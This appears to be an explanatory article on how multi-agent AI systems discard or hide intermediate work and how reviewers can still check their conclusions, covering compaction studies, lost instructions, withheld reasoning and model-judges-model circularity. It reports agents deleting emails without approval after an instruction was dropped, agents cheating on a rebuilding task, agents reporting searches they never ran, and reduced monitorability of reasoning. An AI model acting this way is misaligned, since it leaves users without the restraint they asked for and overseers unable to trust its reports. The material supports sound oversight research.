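# Verifying conclusions from multi-agent AI systems when intermediate work is discarded or spread across agents

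## How teams of AI agents reach a conclusion, and what there is to check

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and combine their results into one answer. Each agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a web search or a calculator, and acting on what the tools return. People use these systems to survey markets, review scientific literature, write software and look up facts about companies. The user usually receives a finished report. The searches, calculations and doubts behind it fill far more text than the report does, and by then the agents have deleted much of that text, shortened it, or left it where the reader cannot look. Verifying the conclusion means working out whether it is reliable from what the reader can still see.

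### From question to report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, the Research feature of the company's Claude assistant. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan to an external memory. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. The subagents work in parallel. Each one searches, assesses the results, searches again and sends its findings back. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts more subagents or stops. After it stops, a separate CitationAgent goes through the draft report and the collected documents to find the places in those documents that the report can cite for its statements.

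Each agent in this arrangement has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). In 2025 the lead agent's window held 200,000 tokens and the system cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent saves its plan first. A subagent can read dozens of files in its own window without adding their contents to the lead agent's. Anthropic's developer documentation lists it as a benefit that tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent and only its final message returns.

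A fact from a web page therefore reaches the user only if the subagent includes it in its summary and the lead agent then includes it in the report. Each transfer of a message, summary or stored note is a handoff. Some systems have many more handoffs. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer guide from July 2026, describes subagents that start their own subagents, with no fixed limit on how many levels this can continue. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's system, subagents could not consult one another while they worked, and the lead agent could not redirect them. A subagent with a doubt that another could have settled could only record it in its summary.

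The CitationAgent starts work only after the research is over. It looks for a passage that fits a sentence, which may not be the passage the sentence came from. A calculation that a subagent made along the way, or a caveat it gave about a number, may have no document to cite.

Firms accept these drawbacks because the division of labour works. Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. The models in that test are several generations old, but the design is still in use. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, as trained to divide work and delegate it to subagents.

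### Why agents discard their work

Developers discard text to save both space and money. A team of agents uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, by Anthropic's count, and a long task can outgrow any context window. But windows have grown too, and space alone would not explain how readily developers discard text. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a price of $10 per million input tokens. An agent ordinarily resends its whole context to the model at every step, so 500,000 tokens of old search results add about $5 to each step at that price, before any discount for text the provider has recently processed.

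Developers respond with compaction, which means replacing an agent's earlier working text with a shorter version or deleting it. OpenAI offers it as a setting for long conversations. When the text crosses a threshold, the server condenses the earlier context into an encrypted item and continues from there. OpenAI describes this item in its documentation as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In its multi-agent mode of July 2026, OpenAI turned compaction on automatically and applied it separately to the lead agent and each subagent.

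The remaining reason to discard old text is that agents often give better answers without it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, calls it "context pollution" when logs and exploratory notes bury useful information, and "context rot" when performance declines as less relevant detail piles up. It advises developers to have subagents return summaries instead of raw output.

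Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *AgentSwing*. They gave three openly available models 200 questions from BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. Each model had a window of 128,000 tokens. Agents using strategies that clear old text could take up to 400 turns, each made up of reasoning, a tool call and its result. In the baseline, the agent kept everything and failed if the window filled up before it had an answer. Under discard-all, the agent deleted its entire history whenever the text passed a set threshold, then started again with only the user's question. Of two milder strategies, one kept a summary and the other kept the last five turns. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

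| What the agent keeps | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Tongyi-DR-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, until the window is full | 39.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| The question and a summary | 48.0 | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| The last five turns | 52.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| The question only (discard-all) | 50.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

With 200 questions a difference of five points could be chance. The gains from discard-all, between 10 and 14.5 points, are harder to dismiss.

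To explain them, Feng and colleagues split success into two probabilities. One, written η, is the chance that the agent reaches an answer before it runs out of room or turns. The other, ρ, is the chance that an answer is correct once the agent has reached it. The success rate is their product, η × ρ. Agents that kept everything usually had the highest η and the lowest ρ: they finished more often and were wrong more often when they did. Under discard-all a single attempt is shorter and less likely to finish, but the agent gets several. If each attempt has a chance η₁ of finishing and the attempts are roughly independent, N attempts give

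η = 1 − (1 − η₁)^N

so that with a 40% chance per attempt, four attempts produce an answer 87% of the time. Extra attempts are only part of the story, however. For the two models on which the team varied the threshold, it also compared accuracy on just those questions that the agent finished at every setting, and accuracy still fell as the permitted context grew. Long contexts seem to make the answers themselves worse.

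It is less clear how far this carries over to other work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, discard-all added only one to two points. Both tests also compare a final answer with a key, so the scores don't measure whether the agent kept its reasons. An agent that found contrary evidence in its second attempt can answer in its fourth with no trace of that evidence left, and still get a perfect score if the answer matches the key. Feng and colleagues get their best results (60.0, 62.5 and 60.5 on BrowseComp) from a method that discards even more. It runs several of these strategies side by side for a few turns, lets the model pick the most promising continuation and drops the rest. Designers therefore have good reason to keep deleting, even though experiments on compaction have measured losses. A checking method that depends on keeping all the text in the agents'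 windows would work against the deletion that makes the agents accurate.

### Work that nobody saw in the first place

Some of the missing work was never visible. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares the lead agent to an employer who cannot watch the staff. According to the paper, the lead agent lacks information because context windows are finite, nobody can read model parameters as reasons, and models reveal their reasoning selectively or not at all. The paper is mainly concerned with subagents that pursue their own aims and have something to hide, but a well-behaved subagent that leaves a doubt out of its summary leaves the lead agent just as uninformed.

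Reasoning here means the text that a model generates while it works on a problem, before it replies. The large providers withhold this text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newer models return an empty field by default. The reply also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer can send back so that the model can continue where it left off. Another model may be unable to use it. For example, if a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the earlier reasoning is dropped. Developers also can't rely on asking the model to write its reasoning into the reply, because several of the newer models may refuse.

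OpenAI's policy is similar. According to its *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, developers could request a summary of a model's reasoning but never see the raw text. As of July 2026, OpenAI's multi-agent mode did not support even the summary, and it encrypted the messages between agents. Developers could see which agent had written to which, but not what it had written.

Operators, the people who run such a system, can inspect more than readers, who normally get the report and its citations. In October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API, a separate product, let operators inspect each subagent's history through saved records, although the live stream of events left out some messages. OpenAI's example code from November prints the lead agent's text for the user and sends the subagents' text to a separate log. Anthropic added full tracing to its research system after users complained that agents were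 missing obvious information and the engineers could not see why. An operator who arranges for storage before the run can keep the tool calls, their results and whatever text the provider returns in readable form.

Better access to the reasoning would be of limited help. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored.

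### A margin that rose, or did not

Suppose that an investor asks a team of agents whether a certain firm has become more profitable. The lead agent gives last year's accounts to one subagent and this year's to another. The first returns an operating profit of 48 on revenue of 400, in millions. The other finds a profit of 63 on revenue of 420, and writes in its working notes that the 63 appears to include a one-off gain of 12.6, which it has not been able to confirm. Its summary for the lead agent contains the 63 and the 420. The lead agent divides:

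- last year: 48 / 400 = 12%
- this year: 63 / 420 = 15%

The report states that the firm's operating margin rose from 12% to 15% and that the business has become more profitable. The citations lead to the right pages of the accounts. But without the gain, this year's profit is 50.4 on revenue of 420, a margin of 12%, the same as before. Nothing in the report shows this, or that anyone had doubts. The word "unconfirmed" disappeared along with the number it qualified. Handoffs often omit whether anyone has checked a claim.

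A careful reader would not catch the problem by checking the report more closely. Anthropic had a language model grade its system's reports on criteria that included whether the claims match the sources, whether the cited sources match the claims, whether the report covers everything the user asked for, and whether it uses primary sources over secondary ones. The margin report does well on all of these. Its figures are in the accounts, its citations are accurate, it covers both years, and a firm's accounts are a primary source.

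"Is this report reliable?" is too coarse a question here, because it runs together three things that can have different answers.

**Did the reported events happen?** The investor may want to know whether a subagent really opened this year's accounts and read 63 there, since language models sometimes report searches they never ran. The investor can check this against a record of the tool calls that nobody could have altered afterwards. Running the whole system again would not show what the first team did. Anthropic observes that agents take different paths from one run to the next even with identical instructions, so a second team might notice the gain or miss it regardless of what the first team did. In the example, everything that the report describes did happen.

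**Does the evidence support the conclusion?** A conclusion consists of claims, which are single statements that evidence can support or refute. The justification of a claim is the set of observations and inference steps behind it. An observation is information from outside the models, such as a figure in the accounts. Whether a claim is supported depends on which evidence one counts. The four figures in the report support the claim that the margin rose. With the subagent's note included, they no longer support the claim that the business became more profitable, at least until someone explains the 12.6. The investor can assess only the evidence they received, but the team had found more. Methods that record what supports each claim, or that lay out an argument step by step, are meant to close this gap.

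Whether the conclusion is true depends on the firm and on exactly what is being claimed. "The reported operating margin rose from 12% to 15%" is true whatever the gain turns out to be. The investor cares about a different claim, "The business has become more profitable", which may be true or false. If the 12.6 is ordinary income that will recur every year, the subagent's suspicion was mistaken and the report is right, though by luck. A conclusion can also follow properly from its sources and be false because the sources are bad. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms, websites that exist to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. A complete and honest record of the agents' work would have shown that the note existed and that the conclusion ignored it, but somebody would still have to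 find out from the firm what the 12.6 was to learn whether the business has become more profitable.

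## What is lost when earlier work is shortened or deleted

In the margin example, the subagent's doubt about the 12.6 existed only in its working notes. How the system shortened those notes determines whether a reviewer (any person or program that examines the conclusion later) can still find that doubt. Some ways of shortening notes remove much more of the justification than others.

An agent can clear old tool results and keep everything else. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that replaces the output of an old call with a placeholder and keeps the tool's name and arguments. From this record, a reviewer could see that the subagent opened this year's accounts, read what it wrote about them, and open them again. Repeating the call works for an annual report, which will be the same next month, but works badly for a web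 search or a share price, where the result may have changed.

If the agent clears its reasoning instead, the tool calls and their results remain, but the text connecting them is lost. The reviewer still has the 63 and the 420 and can repeat the division. The remark that the 63 appears to include a one-off gain is gone, and nothing marks where it was. A careful reviewer might find the gain in the accounts, but would have no hint to look for it.

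A summary replaces the agent's tool calls, results and reasoning with new text written by a model. It usually describes what the agent did and found, but does not usually mark which statements came from a document and which the model inferred. It also often omits labels such as "unconfirmed" that appeared in the original work.

Many systems combine these methods. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes one in which a lead agent can bring in up to eight specialist agents. Each agent first clears its older, longer tool results. If its text keeps growing, it summarizes the older part. If even the recent part is too long, the system removes reasoning from it. But the system also saves the earlier detail outside the context window, in a trace that the agent can consult.

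Other agents store a full transcript but carry on from the summary alone. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the expense and delay of writing a new summary for every question. For Claude Fable 5, at July 2026 prices, a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. An operator can still search the transcript.

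### How much the shortened text can hold

An agent compacts its earlier work before a reviewer asks questions about it, so it has to decide what to keep without knowing what the questions will be. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game against an opponent who represents whatever the agent will need to know later.

In the Context Selection Game, an opponent fixes a collection of items, such as error messages, instructions or design decisions, each with a size. The agent keeps some of them, up to a total size B, and discards the rest, as it does when it clears old tool results. Then a question arrives, and the agent scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well the kept items answer it. Its error is one minus the score.

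In the Context Generation Game, the agent can write any message that fits into B bits. A function called the condenser turns the items into the message, and another function, the interpreter, uses the message and the question to produce an answer. For an agent that summarizes, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the later call that reads it.

An agent that can write any message can save a lot of space compared with one that can only keep or drop items. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name, and the question is which of them were present. A message with one bit per possible item answers this perfectly in 1,024 bits. An agent limited to keeping or dropping names needs room for all 1,024 of them, which take 10,240 bits.

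The generation game is equivalent to one-way communication, a problem computer scientists had already studied. In one-way communication, Alice holds some data and sends Bob a single message, which he must use to answer a question about data he has never seen. The main theorem of *Context Compaction Theory* is that the smallest budget B that keeps the error at or below ε equals the length of the shortest message that lets Alice and Bob do the same. The proof treats the condenser as Alice's strategy and the interpreter as Bob's, so any solution to one problem solves the other with the same error on every input. Known limits on one-way communication therefore also apply to summaries.

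The standard example is the index problem. Alice has the answers to 1,000 independent yes/no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no. Bob will have to answer one of them, and Alice does not know which. How long must her message be if Bob is to be right 90% of the time, whichever question he gets? Write X₁ to X₁₀₀₀ for the answers, M for the message, b for its length in bits and I for the information that one thing carries about another. Then

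b ≥ I(X; M) ≥ I(X₁; M) + … + I(X₁₀₀₀; M) ≥ 1,000 × (1 − H(0.1)) ≈ 531

The first step holds because b bits cannot carry more than b bits of information. The second holds because the answers are independent, so information in M about one answer is not counted again for another. The last step uses H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469, the uncertainty in bits that remains about a yes/no answer that can be guessed with 90% accuracy. The uncertainty was one bit before the message, so the message must have supplied at least 0.531 bits per question. The obvious method, storing 800 randomly chosen answers and guessing the other 200, also reaches 90% but takes 800 bits.

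The 531-bit requirement is small, about 66 characters of plain text, but it grows in proportion to the number of questions. If the agent's work produces 10,000 independent answers and the summary stays at 531 bits, the same formula caps average accuracy below 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The facts in a real investigation overlap, which lowers the requirement, but a summary of fixed length still has to omit more detail as the work behind it grows.

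Tirmazi and colleagues give an example closer to an auditor's job. An agent lists the outside packages a program depends on, and someone later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could name any package, so a summary that always gives the right answer must contain enough information to recover the full set of dependencies, which takes about as much space as the names themselves.

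The theorem covers a single compaction and a questioner who has not seen the summary. It does not cover a reviewer who reads the report first and then asks about its weakest-looking statement, but such a reviewer can only be harder to satisfy than one who asks blindly, so 531 bits remains a minimum. The theorem also does not establish whether a language model can find or read a good encoding.

In the one test that Tirmazi and colleagues ran, a model could not reliably tell which web addresses had been on a list after its context was shortened. They put 15,000 addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. The instructions said that the only later questions would be whether a given address had been on the list. After each of three runs, they asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses that had been there. The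 error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, the model was wrong 2% of the time.

The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, so even a perfect encoding would have failed on roughly a quarter of the questions. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing set membership, would have failed on about a third at that size. The model instead described the kinds of address in the list. The task was artificial and involved a single service, and few reports depend on 15,000 arbitrary strings. But a reviewer who asks whether the agents looked at a particular document is asking the same sort of question, and can't answer it from a general description of the documents.

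### What models write into summaries

Summaries also contain statements that the earlier work does not support. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the compaction prompts of 29 agent systems and found that 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. The model that writes the summary is therefore planning as well as reporting, and the agent that continues from the summary cannot tell the plans from the facts.

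To see what summarizing does, Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents do chores for made-up users. The agent used the summarizing prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Of the 44 runs that failed, nine came from a scenario whose official solution contradicted its own data. For the other 35, annotators traced the failed test back to the action that caused it. In 29 of these runs, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary. Earlier tool results supported only 4 of those 29 entries, contradicted 3, and contained nothing to support the other 22.

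In one of these tasks, a user asks the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. A reviewer who had only the summary would conclude that the agent followed the user's instruction.

The annotators were language models, although two independent rounds of annotation agreed on every run. All 35 failures came from 10 scenarios, so they are less varied than 35 separate failures would be. Counting each pattern of failure once per scenario gives 19 failures, 15 of which followed a summary entry. A bad entry does not always lead to failure. In another task, two runs obeyed an invented instruction and failed, while the third succeeded with the same entry in its summary.

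Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, splits each new summary into entries and retrieves the tool results most relevant to them. A small judging model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool result or from the previous summary. The system deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. On AppWorld's test tasks, the share that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% without compaction. The gains in the other three combinations of model and test were smaller, between 2.1 and 7.1 points.

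This filter checks whether an entry has a source, which had little bearing on whether the entry was correct. Entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time, and entries without one 90.6%. The judge also identifies only 64.2% of the entries that have a source, so the filter discards many that a reviewer could have traced. The judge also classifies the agent's own interpretations as unsupported. The suspicion that a profit of 63 includes a one-off gain is an interpretation, so unless the accounts state this plainly, the filter could well delete the suspicion and keep the profit figure.

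Deleting a model's working can lower its accuracy even when a summary of the results is kept. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in alternating blocks, one for working something out and one for stating the outcome. They then deleted each block of working as soon as its outcome was complete. The working averaged 688.5 tokens and the outcome 103.2, so this saved about 85% of the space. Across seven sets of problems, the average score fell from 73.6 to 67.2, a reported relative loss of 8.76%. The loss was largest on AIME24, a hard competition, where the score fell from 63.3 to 46.7.

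Part of that loss comes from the crude way the training data was made. Sarwar and colleagues cut existing solutions into steps wherever words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" appeared, and had a different model write the outcomes. But their explanation for the loss applies to any summary. If the outcome misstates what the working established, the model cannot recover the true result once the working is deleted, and neither can a reviewer.

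### Instructions that disappear

A reviewer also has to know what rules the work was supposed to follow. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to instructions that restrict how an agent does its job when its context is compacted into a summary. In the first experiment, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted user told it to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

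The team then built a larger test, ConPACT. They inserted 15 different instructions into 50 long histories in each of three settings (chat, tool use and web research). On average, 17% of the instructions survived compaction. Instructions about how the agent should arrive at an answer survived least often under every method. An example would be "Confirm each figure against the audited accounts."

The average covers very different methods. Two methods that do not use a language model to write a summary, one of which keeps only the five most recent turns, preserved none of the instructions placed at the start. GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. In two of the three settings, the histories were artificial because the researchers had joined separate conversations. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 instructions that occurred naturally in software projects.

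Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. The losses were again uneven. Summaries dropped 6.2% of requests for features, 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The 17% figure therefore seems too pessimistic for widely used products, but the instructions a reviewer would check the work against are still the most likely to be lost.

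Instructions can be lost even when nothing is rewritten, as happens with the five-turn method in ConPACT. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, attribute the loss to rewriting, based on an earlier comparison by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents that cleared old tool results solved as many software problems as agents that summarized. The comparison does not support that conclusion because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both kinds of agent kept the original task in view throughout, so neither could lose its rules. An instruction survives if something protects it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got retention above 90% in all three settings by having a small model copy each instruction from the user's messages into a separate list that compaction never touches.

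### When the task does not suffer

There is good evidence that agents can do without much of their old reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, had an agent discard about 80% of its reasoning blocks after each step, choosing those most predictable to another model. The agent kept all its actions and their results. On 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use, its average score rose from 69.9 to 71.8. Its security score rose by 22.9 points, while its scores in the other three fields fell by between 2.2 and 6.4. Still, on a subset of 80 tasks, an agent that deleted all its old reasoning scored 71.8, compared with 62.7 for the unmodified agent.

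The researchers argue that an agent's reasoning can be discarded once its content exists somewhere else. In controlled trials, deleting all earlier reasoning reduced the agent's score from 0.872 to 0.675, but deleting it made no difference in trials where the agent had already written the relevant code to a file. When the researchers hid an error message the agent had already seen, the agent reran the command and got the same message.

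This only works while the actions and results are still available. In *StepKV*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed whole steps, including tool results, from the memory of question-answering agents. Scores fell in every variant they tried, and fell most when they removed the step just before the current one.

Salle and colleagues tested larger projects, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two models from early 2026, although GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run at the lower setting. The agents' progress was in files, which they could reread.

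Does this success mean that somebody could still check the work? In the program-rebuilding task the agents started with three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule stayed lost. The scores did not register any of this, because they came from tests of how the finished program behaved. (Some agents cheated, but they had started before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules cannot explain why.)

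Like the BrowseComp scores, these do not measure whether anyone could still justify the result. This matters less for software, because a reviewer can run the finished program and anyone can repeat its tests. A research report seldom comes with such a test. When Wang, Luo and colleagues say that reasoning is replaceable, they mean for an agent that has to choose its next action. A reviewer may want to know which explanations the agent rejected, but finished code and reports seldom include them.

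Developers who tune a system for accuracy alone also have little reason to keep a copy of the complete history, although saving one takes few resources and makes deletion safe for a reviewer. Salle and colleagues tried saving the history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where the file was. No agent scored higher, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one test fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

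### Rebuilding support afterwards

If nobody kept a record, a reviewer can try to reconstruct the justification from whatever the agents left behind. KC and Budathoki (2026) measured a similar kind of reconstruction in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software-repair tasks, froze the files, and had another agent take over. Some successors received only the files and the original task. Others also received the first agent's full trace, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty. The first agent always ran on Qwen, and the successors ran on Qwen, Gemma or Devstral, all openly available models of moderate size. Each cell of the table shows the share of tasks solved, followed by the median number of events (model actions and tool results) the successor needed.

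| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%; 99 | 42.5%; 49 | 34.3%; 175 |
| Files and full trace | 52.5%; 41 | 49.2%; 21 | 49.2%; 73 |
| Files and summary | 51.4%; 53 | 44.2%; 33 | 43.6%; 123 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8%; 55 | 43.6%; 39 | 44.8%; 125 |

Successors given only the files took more than twice as many events as those that also had the trace. They used these events to inspect changed files, repeat tests and work out what the first agent had been trying to do. The effect on success was smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma the gains from either kind of notes could be due to chance. The success rates in the table are also inflated for all successors, because the files were already correct at 61 of the 181 points. At the 110 points where work remained, successors with only the files succeeded 13.6% to 23.6% of the time, and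 those with the most helpful extra material succeeded 23.6% to 28.2% of the time.

Reconstruction took the most work after the first agent had failed a test and begun to respond to it. At that point, the median rose to 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral when the successor had only files. The files contained the latest edit but didn't show which test had failed or why the agent had made the change. A finished product contains few traces of failed attempts, which are often what a reviewer most needs to see.

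KC and Budathoki measured what it takes to continue the work, and checking it might take more or less. Software is also a favourable case, because the files hold most of the substance and the tests can be rerun. For a market survey, the only file may be the report itself.

The reviewer can also rerun the whole job and compare the conclusions. Min and Chen's results give an idea of how consistent reruns are. Without compaction, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of AppWorld's test tasks on average over three runs, but only 78.6% in all three. The difference of 5.5 points must come from tasks that the agent solved once or twice. Each of these counts as one third or two thirds of a solved task in the average, so between 8% and 17% of tasks had mixed results. With OpenClaw's summaries, the figures were 76.8% and 64.3%, which means between 19% and 38% of tasks had mixed results. The gap between the average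 and the share solved in all three runs also widened in two of the three other combinations of model and test, and stayed the same in the last.

Compaction thus seems to make reruns less consistent, probably because each run continues from a differently worded summary. Small differences can grow quickly. When Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted a random 10% of an agent's old reasoning, it read 60.5% less text in total over the task, but deleting 20% reduced the total by only 44%. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of that, but the agents were evidently taking quite different routes. Outside a simulation, the sources also change between runs, as web pages disappear and databases are updated.

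A different answer on the second run therefore does not refute the first. Agreement between runs is better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. The 35 failures that Min and Chen examined came from only 10 scenarios, and Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments with deliberately planted faults in which retrying reproduced the same errors. A rerun with a different model or different starting sources is a better test.

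The reviewer's reconstruction is also a new justification, which may not be the one the first team relied on. Suppose the investor hires an analyst to reread both years' accounts, and the analyst finds nothing wrong. The investor then has new support for the report, but still doesn't know that one of the agents had a doubt, or what in the accounts prompted it.

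## How unverified claims come to pass as verified between agents

Suppose the lead agent in the margin example takes one more precaution. Before it writes the report, it sends the claim "The business has become more profitable" to another subagent and asks whether the analysis holds up. This reviewer gets the four figures, repeats the two divisions and replies that the conclusion is justified. The system marks the claim as validated. Nobody has reopened the accounts, and the reviewer never saw the note about the 12.6, yet the claim now has a better verification status than before. (Verification status means whether anyone has checked a claim, who did so and against what.)

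A claim can also come to be treated as verified without any review, when a summary repeats it but leaves out the word "unconfirmed". Either way, the claim's wording may be unchanged, so someone looking for distorted facts would find none.

### When a model's opinion counts as an observation

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, give the first of these failures a name and a formal account. They offer an argument and no experiments. Their term for what supports a claim is warrant, and they write the warrant of a claim P as

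warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

where O is the set of observations behind P and I is the set of inference rules that lead from O to P. The rules must be ones whose correctness somebody has established separately, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. A step in the agents' work strengthens P only if it adds an observation or a validated rule. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly supported claim crosses some boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with a higher standing although no such step took place.

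Tools are the usual boundary because common agent frameworks treat whatever a tool returns as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three classes:

- An **observer** reads the state of the world, as a database query or a sensor does.
- A **computation** transforms existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting or filtering them.
- A **generator** produces new statements. Any tool with a language model inside it belongs here.

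The output of an observer or a computation can serve as an observation, but a generator's output cannot. If a developer wraps a language model in a tool called "risk_expert", an ordinary framework will store its answer, "High risk", the same way it stores a database reading. In the margin example, an observer opens the accounts and a computation divides 63 by 420, but the reviewer's verdict and the subagent's summary both come from generators, even though the 63 in the summary came from the accounts. Unless the system keeps the original tool result, the lead agent has only a model's report of that figure.

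The theorem of inevitable self-licensing holds that circular justification cannot be eliminated from systems that meet three assumptions:

1. The outputs of agents and tools are all statements of one type, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever class of tool produced it.
3. The system gives each statement a standing (assert it, assert it conditionally, or refuse), and statements generated by models can influence that standing.

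In the proof, an agent generates a claim p₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns a statement p₂, such as "The analysis is correct". The second assumption makes p₂ an observation, and the third lets it help determine the standing of p₁. But p₂ is the same type of statement as p₁ and comes from the same kind of process, so the system has used its own output to license its own output. A stronger second model would not help, because no step in the proof depends on how good that model is. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that having one model judge another is "structurally unsound" unless the system distinguishes between the classes of tool. They propose giving up the second assumption, labeling generators as generators and keeping their results out of O.

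### Whether a second model's review is worth anything

The argument is weakest where it moves from "the same type of statement" to "the same kind of process". Under the first assumption, a database reading is also the same type of statement, yet nobody would call a claim circular because a database supports it. The second model's support is circular only if that model has no information the first one lacked, and none of the three assumptions guarantees that.

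The result also depends heavily on the definition of warrant. If only observations and validated rules can add to warrant, a model's opinion adds nothing, even if the model is nearly always right. But an opinion that is usually right is evidence in the everyday sense. Suppose 80% of an agent's claims are correct, and a reviewer gives the right verdict on 78% of the true claims and 78% of the false ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by 0.78/0.22, from 4 to 1 up to about 14 to 1, which raises the probability from 80% to 93%. The reviewer's verdict is therefore still useful, although the theorem gives a good reason not to store it as an observation about the firm.

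The 78% is realistic for a reviewer who can see the source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) of the company Hosho tested how well three models judged whether statements contained errors. Each model's score was the average of the share of faulty statements it flagged and the share of sound statements it left alone, so guessing would earn 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. At 58% accuracy, a reviewer's approval would raise the 80% in the example to only 85%. Using a more expensive model did not make up for the missing source, although the three models' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

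In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. One passage did give a range, $100 to $300 per square foot, but a judge that saw only the assistant's answer passed it all three times.

Reviewing work without seeing the source can do harm if agents act on the review. When a system revised its answers on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without giving it any feedback raised the share to 87%.

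However, some errors are visible in the work itself, and a second reader can help find these without any new source. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by another developer's model raised the figure to 56.7%. This pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being more capable rather than more independent. Even different models are only partly independent. Song cites an earlier analysis by Kim and colleagues in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so five approvals from similar models are much weaker evidence than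 five independent checks.

An objection is also more useful than an approval. A reviewer who objects usually points to something anyone can check, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs, whereas an approval like "The conclusion is justified" gives the next reader nothing specific to check.

The case is different if the reviewer consults new sources. Suppose the second subagent opens this year's accounts and finds a footnote about the sale of a warehouse for a gain of 12.6. This step counts under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition because it adds an observation to O. But the observation is only the footnote, and the reviewer's sentence "the conclusion does not follow" is still the output of a generator. If the system stores the two separately, a later reader can accept the footnote and still dispute the sentence.

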